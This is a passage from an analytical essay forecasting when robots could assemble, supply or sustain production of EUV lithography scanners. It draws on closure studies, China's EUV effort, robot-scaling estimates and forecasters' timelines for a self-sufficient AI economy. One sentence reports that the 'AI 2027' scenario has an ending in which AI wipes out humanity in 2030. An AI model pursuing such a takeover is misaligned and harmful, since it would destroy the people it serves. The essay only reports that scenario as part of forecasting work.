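Suppose the old lag was 20 years and learning makes teaching ten times faster. The new lag would be 5.6 years if teaching took up 16 of those 20 years, 11 years if it took up ten, and 16.4 years if it took up four. Nobody has measured how much of the lag was teaching. Historically, the robot itself has accounted for well under half the cost of putting it to work, so setup was clearly a large part of the effort, but setup includes safety fences, conveyors and testing as well as teaching.

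Warehouse picking is the best completed example, and it took about nine years. A team from Delft won Amazon's picking contest in 2016 with a robot that recognised goods using a neural network, and by 2025 Amazon had robots doing similar work in some of its warehouses. This is only one case, and the robots still need human help, but the nine years is close to Brooks's ten and about half the lag of the older factory machines. Ten years therefore seems a better estimate than 20 for how long learning robots will take to become routine in the workshops that make a scanner's parts.

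AI may shorten this time further by doing some of the engineering, as Gemini 4 Argon already does for Google's robots, but it can't do much to reduce the wait when a bearing takes a year to wear out.

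## Parts, suppliers and unwritten know-how

At the assembly milestone, a robot with a worn elbow bearing can replace it with one that people have supplied. At the self-sustaining milestone, robots have to make the bearing, the steel in it and the machines that grind it. The same robot hands might be good enough for both, and for the supply-chain milestone in between. The later milestones are harder because the robots have to know how to make far more things, many of which depend on one another.

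### Von Neumann's sea of parts

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could build a copy of itself. His imaginary machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. After joining the right parts into a second machine, it copies the tape, gives the copy to the new machine and switches that machine on.

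Von Neumann's machine follows the tape to build the new machine and then copies the tape, so the tape never has to describe itself. This resolves the old objection that a machine containing a full description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, points out that the parts in this story are supplied and already quite sophisticated. In the extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into another robot that lacked only the fuse. Building a scanner from delivered parts is much harder, but it also gets easier when the modules arrive more complete.

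Closure is the share of its parts, materials and know-how that a production system can supply for itself. The NASA team distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. It also asked whether a system could make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A workshop that could make every bolt in a scanner, but only one a day, would need more than a century to make all 40,000 or so.

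### NASA's factory on the Moon

The study's design starts with a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon. Robots spread it out over a disc 120 metres across, dig up lunar soil, extract useful materials, cast and cut parts, and assemble them. The factory makes 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough to build a copy of itself. The mass budget includes 22 tonnes for a roof of solar cells, 12 for robots that pave the ground and 4.4 for mining robots. The estimates are rough, with chemical processing put at anywhere from 15 to 76 tonnes.

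The team set aside 3 tonnes for making electronics, but a single EUV scanner can now weigh about 180 tonnes, nearly twice as much as the whole seed. The team also estimated that a description of the factory would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That would fit on a cheap memory stick, but it covers only the know-how that someone has written down.

Full closure may seem impossible, because every new part could need new tools, which need new parts of their own. But the list can come to an end. If making each kind of part requires, on average, *r* kinds that the system didn't already make, and *r* is less than one, then:

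total kinds of part = starting kinds ÷ (1 − *r*)

A system that starts with 10,000 kinds of part ends up with 20,000 if *r* is 0.5 and 100,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* stays at one or more, the list grows without end. But *r* should fall as the list grows, because a new grinding machine uses many of the same bolts, motors and wires as earlier machines. The world economy already makes all its own machines, using human labor. Freitas and Gilbreath conclude that full closure is possible in principle, but that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

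### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Earlier studies estimated that factories in space could reach 90% to 96% closure. Engineers called the parts a factory couldn't make itself "vitamin parts", because it would need only small amounts of them but couldn't do without them. These parts were light and hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, and a scanner contains many of them.

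Measuring closure by weight makes it look easier to achieve than it is. A robot that lacks only its chips is almost complete by weight, but it can't move.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) found a similar pattern in raw materials. To reproduce the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, a lunar factory would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. The first 90% of that kilogram would take at most 14 kilograms of soil, so full closure requires at least 200 times as much digging. The NASA team reduced the requirement to 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product by designing its factory around 18 elements.

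A scanner would be harder to simplify in this way, because its mirrors use molybdenum and its light source uses tin, both of which are rare in lunar soil. At the concentrations in the study, robots would have to process about two tonnes of soil to get one gram of molybdenum. Ore deposits on Earth are far richer, but self-sustaining robots would still need mines for dozens of elements, in many places.

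Ball bearings are also difficult, because a plant that makes a hundred of them needs nearly the same machines as one that makes a million. The balls in a good bearing are round to about a tenth of a micrometre, and factories achieve this by grinding and lapping them in large batches. Bearings are cheap to ship, so a modest number of plants can supply the world, but a self-sufficient system would have to build a whole plant to get a few kilograms of them. The mirrors are an extreme case, because the chamber ZEISS uses to measure them has about as many parts as the scanner itself.

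A scanner also contains many chips, and chip factories need scanners. Robots could start with the chips and scanners people had left, but they would have to be making both themselves before those wore out. They would also need products that aren't part of the scanner. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) lists separate suppliers for blank masks, for the machines that write, inspect and repair masks, and for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer.

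VerWey reports that ASML makes only 15% of an EUV machine itself, so the supply-chain milestone mostly concerns other companies. If robots could do all the work of 99% of the 900 or so firms that supply parts and modules, about nine firms would still need people, and any of them could hold up the machine. Suppliers can be the tightest constraint even when people do the work. Hofman (2022) reports in *Making EUV* that when ASML wanted to go from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, the hardest part was getting its suppliers to expand.

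### How long EUV took people

People already have excellent hands, so the time they take to build a new kind of scanner gives some idea of how much else is involved. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented early EUV images in 1986 to an audience that mostly didn't believe him. Commercial development began in 1997, when Intel and other companies formed a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay for research at American government laboratories. The consortium wanted a machine on the factory floor in 2004. TSMC started using EUV to produce its "5 nm" generation of chips in 2020, 23 years after the consortium began. (The name of a chip generation is a label, not the size of anything on the chip.)

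Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, once predicted that volume production would begin in 2006. When the first phones with EUV-made chips came out in 2019, he admitted he was 13 years late.

According to Hofman, much of the time went into making the light source powerful enough. ZEISS solved the optics, which people had expected to be the biggest problem, fairly early. ASML shipped prototypes in 2006. One of them printed the first full-size test chips in 2008, and a pre-production machine followed in 2010, but the light source was still far too weak. It had to produce about 250 watts for the machine to process 125 wafers an hour, and reaching that power took years of setbacks.

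Some of the delay was commercial. VerWey explains that engineers kept finding ways to print smaller features with DUV, which made EUV less urgent. ASML also ran short of money until Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed about $6 billion in 2012. A team with steady funding and no alternative to EUV might have finished several years sooner. But skilled workers and a good knowledge of older scanners were not enough, since Canon and Nikon, two experienced lithography machine makers, gave up on EUV around 2009 and 2011.

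### The Chinese prototype

China is now trying to repeat the achievement because export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not produced working chips. The government wants it to produce them by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

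Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built the prototype. According to Reuters' sources, copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without their intimate knowledge of the technology. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand. The prototype's weakest point is the optics, which ZEISS supplies only to ASML.

Chinese firms are working on the missing parts. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says has 90% Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts its power at just over 15 watts. That is 6% of what ASML needed, and would be enough for seven or eight wafers an hour if speed rises in proportion to power. The company expects to bring it to market in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*,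 names long-term stability as another major problem.

Even a good light source would be only one module of an EUV machine. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States to relax its export controls.

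### A forecast from a single example

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with the publication The Substrate in 2026, tries to put a date on China's effort. It asks when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, for 5 nm chips in the case of EUV and 7 nm chips in the case of immersion DUV, which places a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Both of its methods use the same sum:

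forecast date = China's starting date + years ASML and its customers took from the matching point

The industry-level method counts from the start of serious development, while the product-level method counts from the ASML machine that most resembles China's latest prototype.

| Method | Period in the ASML example | Years | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, industry level | 1997 (consortium) to 2020 (5 nm production) | 23 | 2015, a national plan that included EUV | 2038 |
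| EUV, industry level | The same | 23 | 2021, when Huawei took a central role | 2044 |
| EUV, product level | 2008 (late demonstration machine) to 2020 | 12 | 2025 prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, product level | 2006 (early demonstration machine) to 2020 | 14 | 2025 prototype | 2039 |
| Immersion DUV, industry level | 1988 (first DUV research machine) to 2018 (7 nm production) | 30 | 2002, founding of the toolmaker SMEE | 2032 |
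| Immersion DUV, industry level | 1991 (ASML's first DUV machine) to 2018 | 27 | 2011, SMEE's first comparable machine | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product level | 2007 to 2015 (ASML machine capable of 7 nm) | 8 | 2025 prototype | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, product level | 2007 to 2018 (7 nm production) | 11 | 2025 prototype | 2036 |

The EUV dates cluster around 2040, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because every EUV calculation relies on the same company, ASML, and ends with the same event in 2020. The ranges reflect only the choice of starting date, not how much China's path might differ from ASML's, which can't be estimated from a single example.

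The product-level match may also slightly overstate China's progress. An ASML demonstration machine had printed test chips by 2008, which the Chinese prototype had not done as of 2025. If China prints its first chips between 2028 and 2030 and then takes 12 years to reach commercial production, as ASML did, production would begin between 2040 and 2042.

AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point and gives reasons to adjust them. China could be faster because ASML has already shown what works. For example, China can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. It can also hire ASML's former staff, steal secrets, take older machines apart, and draw on a state fund of $48 billion. AI could help by writing software and replacing some experiments with simulations.

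ASML improved its machines through years of close work with the world's best chipmakers. Chinese chipmakers are less experienced and have preferred to buy from ASML whenever they could. China's suppliers are also weaker. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresists used with DUV machines and have barely begun research on those for EUV.

Immersion DUV will provide an early test. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company had begun mass production, with about five machines planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. AI Futures Project had cited 2027 as the earliest target for this step, so China is slightly ahead of schedule. But the machines still need more testing, and ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.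 It may still be some time before chipmakers can rely on the Chinese machines for 7 nm chips.

### What the yardstick means for robots

China has thousands of skilled engineers and a great deal of money, but it may still need until about 2040 to build chip-making machines like ASML's. Robots with hands as good as those engineers' could take a similar amount of time if they had to recreate ASML's supply chain without the company's help.

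The supply-chain milestone doesn't require this. ASML, ZEISS and their suppliers could give the robots every drawing, let them practise on the real equipment and correct their mistakes until the build begins. The robots would also need to build only one machine that meets its specification, not a profitable fleet. ASML reached roughly that point in 2013, when it shipped its first production model, 16 years after the consortium began. Much of that time went into inventing things that are now known.

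So the 23 years are a poor estimate of how long robots would take with full cooperation. They are more useful for estimating how long AI systems would take without the people who know the machines. The dispute about unwritten know-how also matters most in that case.

### If everyone who knew how disappeared

In Cotra and Lee, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know specific things, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine. This is tacit knowledge, which skilled people use but have not written down.

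Cotra expects AI systems to have much of this knowledge by then, because companies can profit from training them to do the Taiwanese workers' jobs. Where they lack it, she expects them to manage with textbooks and trial and error, as they would in any other new job.

The Chinese project gives Lee some support, since it apparently depended on ASML veterans even though it had ASML parts to copy. In a 2021 survey that AI Futures Project cites, seven industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chip equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined.

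But the same project shows how people can pass such knowledge on. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn bonuses when they succeed. The films could help train robots as well as colleagues, although it isn't known whether anyone uses them that way.

Lee's example is also harsher than most routes to automation. AI systems that work beside people for years can ask them questions and record the answers before anyone leaves. Lee accepts that an AI might by then hold the information the others need, so the remaining disagreement is about how complete its knowledge would be.

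The gaps are likely to be largest among small suppliers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that companies would have less reason to train AI on obscure components than on the work inside a chip factory. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would handle those components. That may be right for the physical work, but a robot that can operate any polishing machine would still have to find out why a particular batch came out rough.

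How quickly it could find out by trial and error depends on how long each trial takes:

learning time = attempts that must follow one another × time per attempt

If testing a machine setting takes an hour, an AI can make 1,000 attempts in six weeks, but 12 attempts at polishing a mirror take three years if each takes three months. Working on several mirrors at once helps only when the attempts don't depend on each other's results. Better AI would reduce the number of attempts needed but do much less to shorten each one.

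If each attempt takes three months, a single process would need 80 attempts in a row to take 20 years. Lee's "decades" therefore seem unlikely for one missing skill, but more plausible for a whole industry in which thousands of processes have stopped and a fault in one shows up only several steps later.

### Evidence that would decide it

The most direct test would be a small version of Lee's thought experiment. Technicians who had never worked for ASML would try to get a used scanner module through its qualification tests, with all the module's documents but no access to ASML's staff. A second team would do the same with an AI trained on ASML's records. If the first team took ten times as long as ASML's technicians, much of the know-how would be unwritten. If the AI removed most of the difference, Cotra's argument would look much stronger.

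A cheaper version could use older equipment. Reuters found that auctions in China were still selling used ASML lithography machines in October 2025, so a well-funded laboratory might be able to try this without ASML's cooperation.

ASML and ZEISS could also test AI on faults they had withheld from its training. Solving familiar faults faster than engineers do would show that the AI had learned from the records, but it would have to solve the withheld faults to show that it could work out what the records omit.

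The date of China's first working EUV chips will also be informative, though hired veterans and stolen documents make it hard to interpret. AI Futures Project recommends paying less attention to announcements than to whether chipmakers use Chinese machines on real wafers.

Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain, from mines to chip factories, and count how many people each step still needs. Repeating the count every year would show whether automation was reaching the small suppliers or only the large factories. The count would be even more useful if it recorded how many of those people were the only ones who knew how to do their job.

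## How fast robots and factories could multiply

Even if robots could do every job from the mines to the chip factories, there would have to be enough of them. The number of robots hardly matters for the assembly milestone. Intel's first High-NA machine needed about 250 engineers, and at the 2025 rate the world makes that many humanoid robots in less than a week. The supply-chain milestone would need more robots. If each of the roughly 900 firms that supply ASML's parts and modules needed 100, making all 90,000 would take over five years at that rate. The number matters most for the self-sustaining milestone, since Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today.

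### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates in a rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), how long a population of robots would take to double. It assumes today's physical technology, but with cheap and plentiful AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies. For comparison, the robot population's most recent doubling took six years.

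Its first method compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time ≈ value of factories and machines ÷ value they add in a year

For American manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added. It must mean trillions, because manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy that was then worth some $26 trillion. The slip affects both figures equally, so the answer is still about 2.1 years. (A summary table in the note also prints the fraction upside down, but the worked examples have it the right way up.)

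Forethought then adjusts this figure. The true doubling time could be longer, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the calculation leaves out the cost of labour. But automated factories can run day and night, which Forethought expects to outweigh the labour cost. It also assumes that very capable AI managers would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year. Elsewhere in the note, Forethought attributes a sixfold gain to better workers and better-run firms together, but it uses a smaller factor here because new factories are hard to build quickly.

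The simple ratio overstates the doubling time because new machines can start producing before the doubling is complete. If each machine started producing as soon as it was built, the doubling time would fall from 2.1 years to about 1.4. But the ratio also counts all manufacturing output as new machinery, which makes the doubling time look too short. Much of that output is food, medicine and other consumer goods, and the factories that make them can't easily switch to making machinery such as lathes.

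The second method asks how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because a robot can work around the clock, and by two because AI would direct it as well as the most productive people work:

$100,000 for the robot ÷ $240,000 of work a year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

This estimate is too short, because a robot's price covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The factory's owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would constantly need new factories and would have to recover their cost in one year, which would make the factory's share of the price ten times higher. With a two-year doubling time, it would be five times higher. In two years a robot would do $480,000 of work, or 4.8 times its price. (The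 note gives six times.) That would nearly cover the extra cost even if the robot's whole price were factory cost, and much of the price is for metal, motors and electronics.

Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it is possible at all. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then roughly halves this, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. The result is again about a year or less, though Forethought trusts this method less than the first.

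The main text of the note gives a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer figure seems safer because most of the drop from two years to one depends on the gain from AI managers, which nobody has measured.

Forethought's most important assumption, which comes before either calculation, is that robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. This amounts to full closure. If people still had to do some of the work, the supply of people would eventually limit growth, however fast the robots multiplied.

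Growth would probably speed up as robots became cheaper. Forethought infers from other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three half a year each and so on, ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would take about 5.4 years instead of ten. Todd's separate estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* is consistent with this. It assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. Costs would then halve after about three doublings, and a $100,000 robot would cost about $11,000 after ten.

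### How many robots the world could make by 2030

The Epoch AI researchers who rated robots' skills have also studied how quickly factories could turn robots out. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate production in 2025 as follows:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
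| Robot arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

Six months is an unreliable guide to how fast humanoids will multiply, because they started from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or marketing. They can't yet do much useful work. Robot arms may matter more for building scanners, since factories already make over half a million a year and much of the work in a clean room doesn't require legs.

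Denain and Rivière use wartime production as a precedent for what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them surged. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, a ratio of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the ratio was 1.4. These two ratios are the ends of the range they consider most comparable. The range excludes American synthetic rubber, which went from no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year but still took four years to become an industry.

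They suppose the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027. By then they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that rate every nine months, or 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying 2.5 by either 1.4 or 2.2 gives growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, output would be 44 to 170 times higher, or roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

Factories and parts would probably keep the number lower. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

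The tightest limit on parts is the reducer, a precision gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four of another kind, called cycloidal. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, so either kind limits output to:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This is about 30 times the 2025 output, but it assumes that no other industry gets any reducers. Very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But reducers need tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output by 10 to 30 times by 2030.

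For the end of 2030, they consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and they think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. All of these figures depend on the surge in demand at the end of 2027, so they aren't predictions that robots will be capable by then. The figures are also based on human engineers and managers running the expansion. They leave out robots helping to build robots, although that help would speed up the expansion after the first few waves.

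At the plausible rate, building enough robots for a self-sufficient AI would take one to two years. The AI would need 10 million robots to fill 30 million jobs if each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people. This estimate assumes that the robots could do those jobs.

Going from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million in three years means doubling every six to eight months. That is faster than Forethought's estimate, even without robots building robots, because a small industry can draw on the factories and materials of a large economy. Car plants can switch to making robots, as they once switched to making tanks, and the extra steel needed is small compared with what steelworks already produce. Forethought similarly says that new factories become a constraint only once robot makers have used up what existing ones can supply. When the whole economy has to double, it has no outside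 capacity to draw on.

### When the whole economy has to double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an article in AI Frontiers, tries to estimate that slower rate using input-output tables, the American government's records of what each industry buys from every other. Von Neumann, who imagined the machine in a sea of parts, also worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described by such tables can grow.

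With only one industry, the calculation would be:

growth per year = output left after replacing materials and wear ÷ machinery needed for that output

Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and worn-out equipment and requires 70 cents' worth of machines. The remaining 50 cents can buy new machines, so the economy grows by 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 71%, a year. With continuous growth, it doubles in about a year.

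Binder does this for 402 industries at once, using the 2017 tables, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. With construction delays included, it would still double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, doubling would take 20 months.

Unlike Forethought's first method, this method includes the mines, power stations and construction firms that factories depend on, and it doesn't rely on extra gains from AI managers. It does require AI that can do all human cognitive work, and it assumes that such AI could also operate whatever machines the work involves. Binder argues that hardware isn't the obstacle, because people have done skilled work with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s.

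The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy has few robots and mainly makes consumer goods and services. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two.

One objection is that some jobs may resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a good answer for work that people can learn quickly, but a weaker one for polishing EUV mirrors, which workers from other fields couldn't learn in a month. It doesn't apply at all to the self-sustaining milestone.

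The tables are also a poor guide to lithography machines. They describe 2017, two years before the first phones with EUV-made chips, and even with 402 industries they have no separate row for EUV mirrors. Binder finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, but a shortage is harder to cope with than a high price. If ASML can build only 110 EUV machines in a year, customers can't get another that year by offering ten times as much. A robot economy might manage with chips from older DUV machines, in which case the shortage would hold back AI computing more than it held back the factories.

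### The case that chip-making would speed up little

By contrast, an engineer who develops AI for a chip factory guesses that growth in the capacity to make advanced chips would rise only from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. This guess assumes that AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and that capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow. After three years at the highest rate, capacity would be about 11% larger than without the AI and the robots.

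Several steps of the argument are convincing. Machines already move and process the wafers in an advanced chip factory, so humanoids would mainly take over maintenance and repairs. Technicians are scarce, but people can train for entry-level jobs in two or three months. A new chip-making process also needs much physical trial and error. It has thousands of steps, and a change in one may cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to run real wafers to find these defects, and each run can take months, however good the analysis.

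The argument also relies on how slowly ASML can expand, but the engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is right, since it matches the capacity that ASML (2026) gives for its standard EUV machines in 2026. The quarterly figure probably counts every type of lithography machine, since ASML (2025) reported selling 67 and 66 new ones in successive quarters. ASML's *Financial performance* gives 327 lithography machines for the whole of 2025, of which only 48 were EUV. Using the yearly figure throughout makes the bottleneck tighter, so the correction doesn't weaken the argument.

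ASML's plans weaken this argument somewhat, because the 30% increases it envisions for 2027 and 2028 rely on human workers. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and even 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Chipmakers can also get more out of their existing machines by upgrading them. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports €3.3 billion of upgrade sales in a single quarter.

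The engineer would take the possibility of rapid growth more seriously if AI helped ASML increase its output from 65 to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years, a growth rate of about 75% a year. The table shows how much the growth rate matters over a longer period.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 14% a year, the engineer's baseline for advanced chip capacity | 5.3 years | 18 years |
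| 18.2% a year, the engineer's highest figure with AI and robots | 4.1 years | 14 years |
| 30% a year, ASML's plan for EUV machines | 2.6 years | 9 years |
| 75% a year, the engineer's test | 1.2 years | 4 years |
| 100% a year, close to Binder's and Forethought's estimates | 1 year | 3.3 years |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. The first two cover the total chip-making capacity of all factories, which at first grows more slowly than ASML's yearly output because each year's new machines add to a large existing stock.

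Over three years, the engineer and Binder disagree less than it seems. If electricity generation doubles in four years, as Binder expects, it grows by an average of 19% a year, which is close to the engineer's highest figure for chips. Both describe a period when the new factories are still under construction. The engineer's argument applies much less to what happens five or ten years later, when robots might have built more optics workshops and ASML halls.

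### Where lithography would resist

Car companies can refit their plants to make robots, but no other industry has plants it could convert to make EUV mirrors. Van Gerven (2026), in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, says that mirror production isn't easy to scale up and has held back EUV machines before. ZEISS says it can meet the demand. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* is more doubtful, noting that extra floor space doesn't shorten any of the production steps. The projection optics alone of a High-NA machine have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons.

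A slow step doesn't have to limit output, though. If a mirror takes six months, ZEISS can finish twice as many each month by having twice as many in progress. It then needs twice as many polishing machines and more of the huge vacuum chambers used to measure the mirrors, and these also take time to build. ASML already helps pay for this kind of expansion. At the end of 2025, it had lent ZEISS's chip division €1.91 billion and paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics, according to Tom's Hardware.

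Slow steps mainly delay the start of rapid growth. Suppose a new measuring chamber takes a year to build, the mirrors six months, the scanner five and its installation another six. The first additional scanner then starts work 29 months after someone orders the chamber, however many robots are available. The growth rate after that depends on how much each round adds:

doubling time = length of one round ÷ number of doublings in that round

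If every round of expansion doubled capacity, the doubling time would be 29 months, the length of one round. If ZEISS and ASML expanded eightfold in each round, which is three doublings, the doubling time would be less than ten months. To do that, they would have to risk a great deal of money on demand more than two years ahead, so early orders for 2029 and 2030 could help more than faster robots.

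| Stage | Time it takes now | What many capable robots would change | What would still be slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding an optics factory | About four years at ZEISS's main site | Construction, probably by a lot | Getting new measuring chambers to work accurately |
| Making mirrors | Months for each one | The number in progress | Repeated rounds of polishing and measuring |
| Building the scanner | About 22 weeks, with a target of 15 or 16 | Work at night and more scanners at once | Test runs |
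| Installing it | About six months for Intel's first High-NA machine | Shorter manual work | Calibration |
| Tuning a new chip process | One to two years, by the engineer's account | Very little | Wafer runs that take months each |

The four years run from the groundbreaking in May 2022 to the opening of a new office building in July 2026, as reported in Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). Some of the production space may have been ready earlier. Since Chinese builders have finished whole car factories in under a year, much of this time is probably avoidable.

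It is harder to judge how much testing could be shortened. Dassen told TNW that customers are open to ASML's plan for shorter test protocols, so ASML has evidently been testing for longer than it needs to. But extra robots can't shorten a test for slow drift or wear, because the test has to run until the drift or wear appears.

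## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

None of the forecasts below gives a date for robots building a lithography machine. Some concern a whole economy that runs without people, and others concern a small house or an AI that outdoes human researchers. They still help, because robots that could run an economy could presumably also assemble a scanner from delivered parts. For any given year:

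chance that robots can reach the assembly milestone ≥ chance for the supply-chain milestone ≥ chance for the self-sustaining milestone

Anyone who thinks robots will probably be able to sustain an economy by 2036 should be at least as confident that robots could assemble a scanner by then. This doesn't hold if AI becomes self-sufficient through Cotra's tiny, partly biological machines, without any scanners. A forecaster could also expect robots to assemble a scanner in 2033 but doubt that they will ever manage without people in the mines and workshops that supply it.

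### Dates for an economy without people

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thought the machines could probably keep growing for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. In Cotra and Lee, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never arriving. He thinks it is as likely as not to arrive within 50 years.

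In April 2026, Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* gave separate forecasts for adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research and in AI production. Her median for parity is early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Parity requires adequacy, and supremacy requires parity, so in production her median for adequacy can't be later than mid-2032 and her median for supremacy can't be earlier.

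That seems sooner than her January forecast, although "more likely than not within ten years" is compatible with 2032. She may also have changed her mind, because by March she had decided her forecasts for AI software were too cautious.

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post, puts a similar milestone in late 2034. His version requires fully autonomous manufacturing, mining and construction, plus everything needed to win a war, but allows a short period for refitting robots and factories. Greenblatt warns that his dates aren't very stable and had shifted moderately in the previous week.

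Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple chores at about human speed. Full automation would include ASML's suppliers, so Erdil presumably expects robots to be capable of reaching the supply-chain milestone by 2040.

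His opponent in that debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superintelligence (AI that is better than people at nearly everything) in 2027. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecast for Chinese lithography. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story with two endings. In one, AI wipes out humanity in 2030, when robots can already run the economy. That would put the self-sustaining milestone only five years after the story came out. However, the team chose 2027 for the arrival of very capable AI because it was their single most likely year, and their median estimates were later.

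Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the group's newer scenario, Plan A, as a wish list, so it isn't a forecast. In the group's current forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. Such an AI would need no hands, so this forecast doesn't correspond to any of the three milestones. It affects them only if the AI speeds up robotics.

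### Houses, wiring and other smaller tasks

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has a series of robotics questions written with Epoch AI. One is about when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. *Questions by exmateriae* lists the current estimate as August 2032, based on only 16 forecasters.

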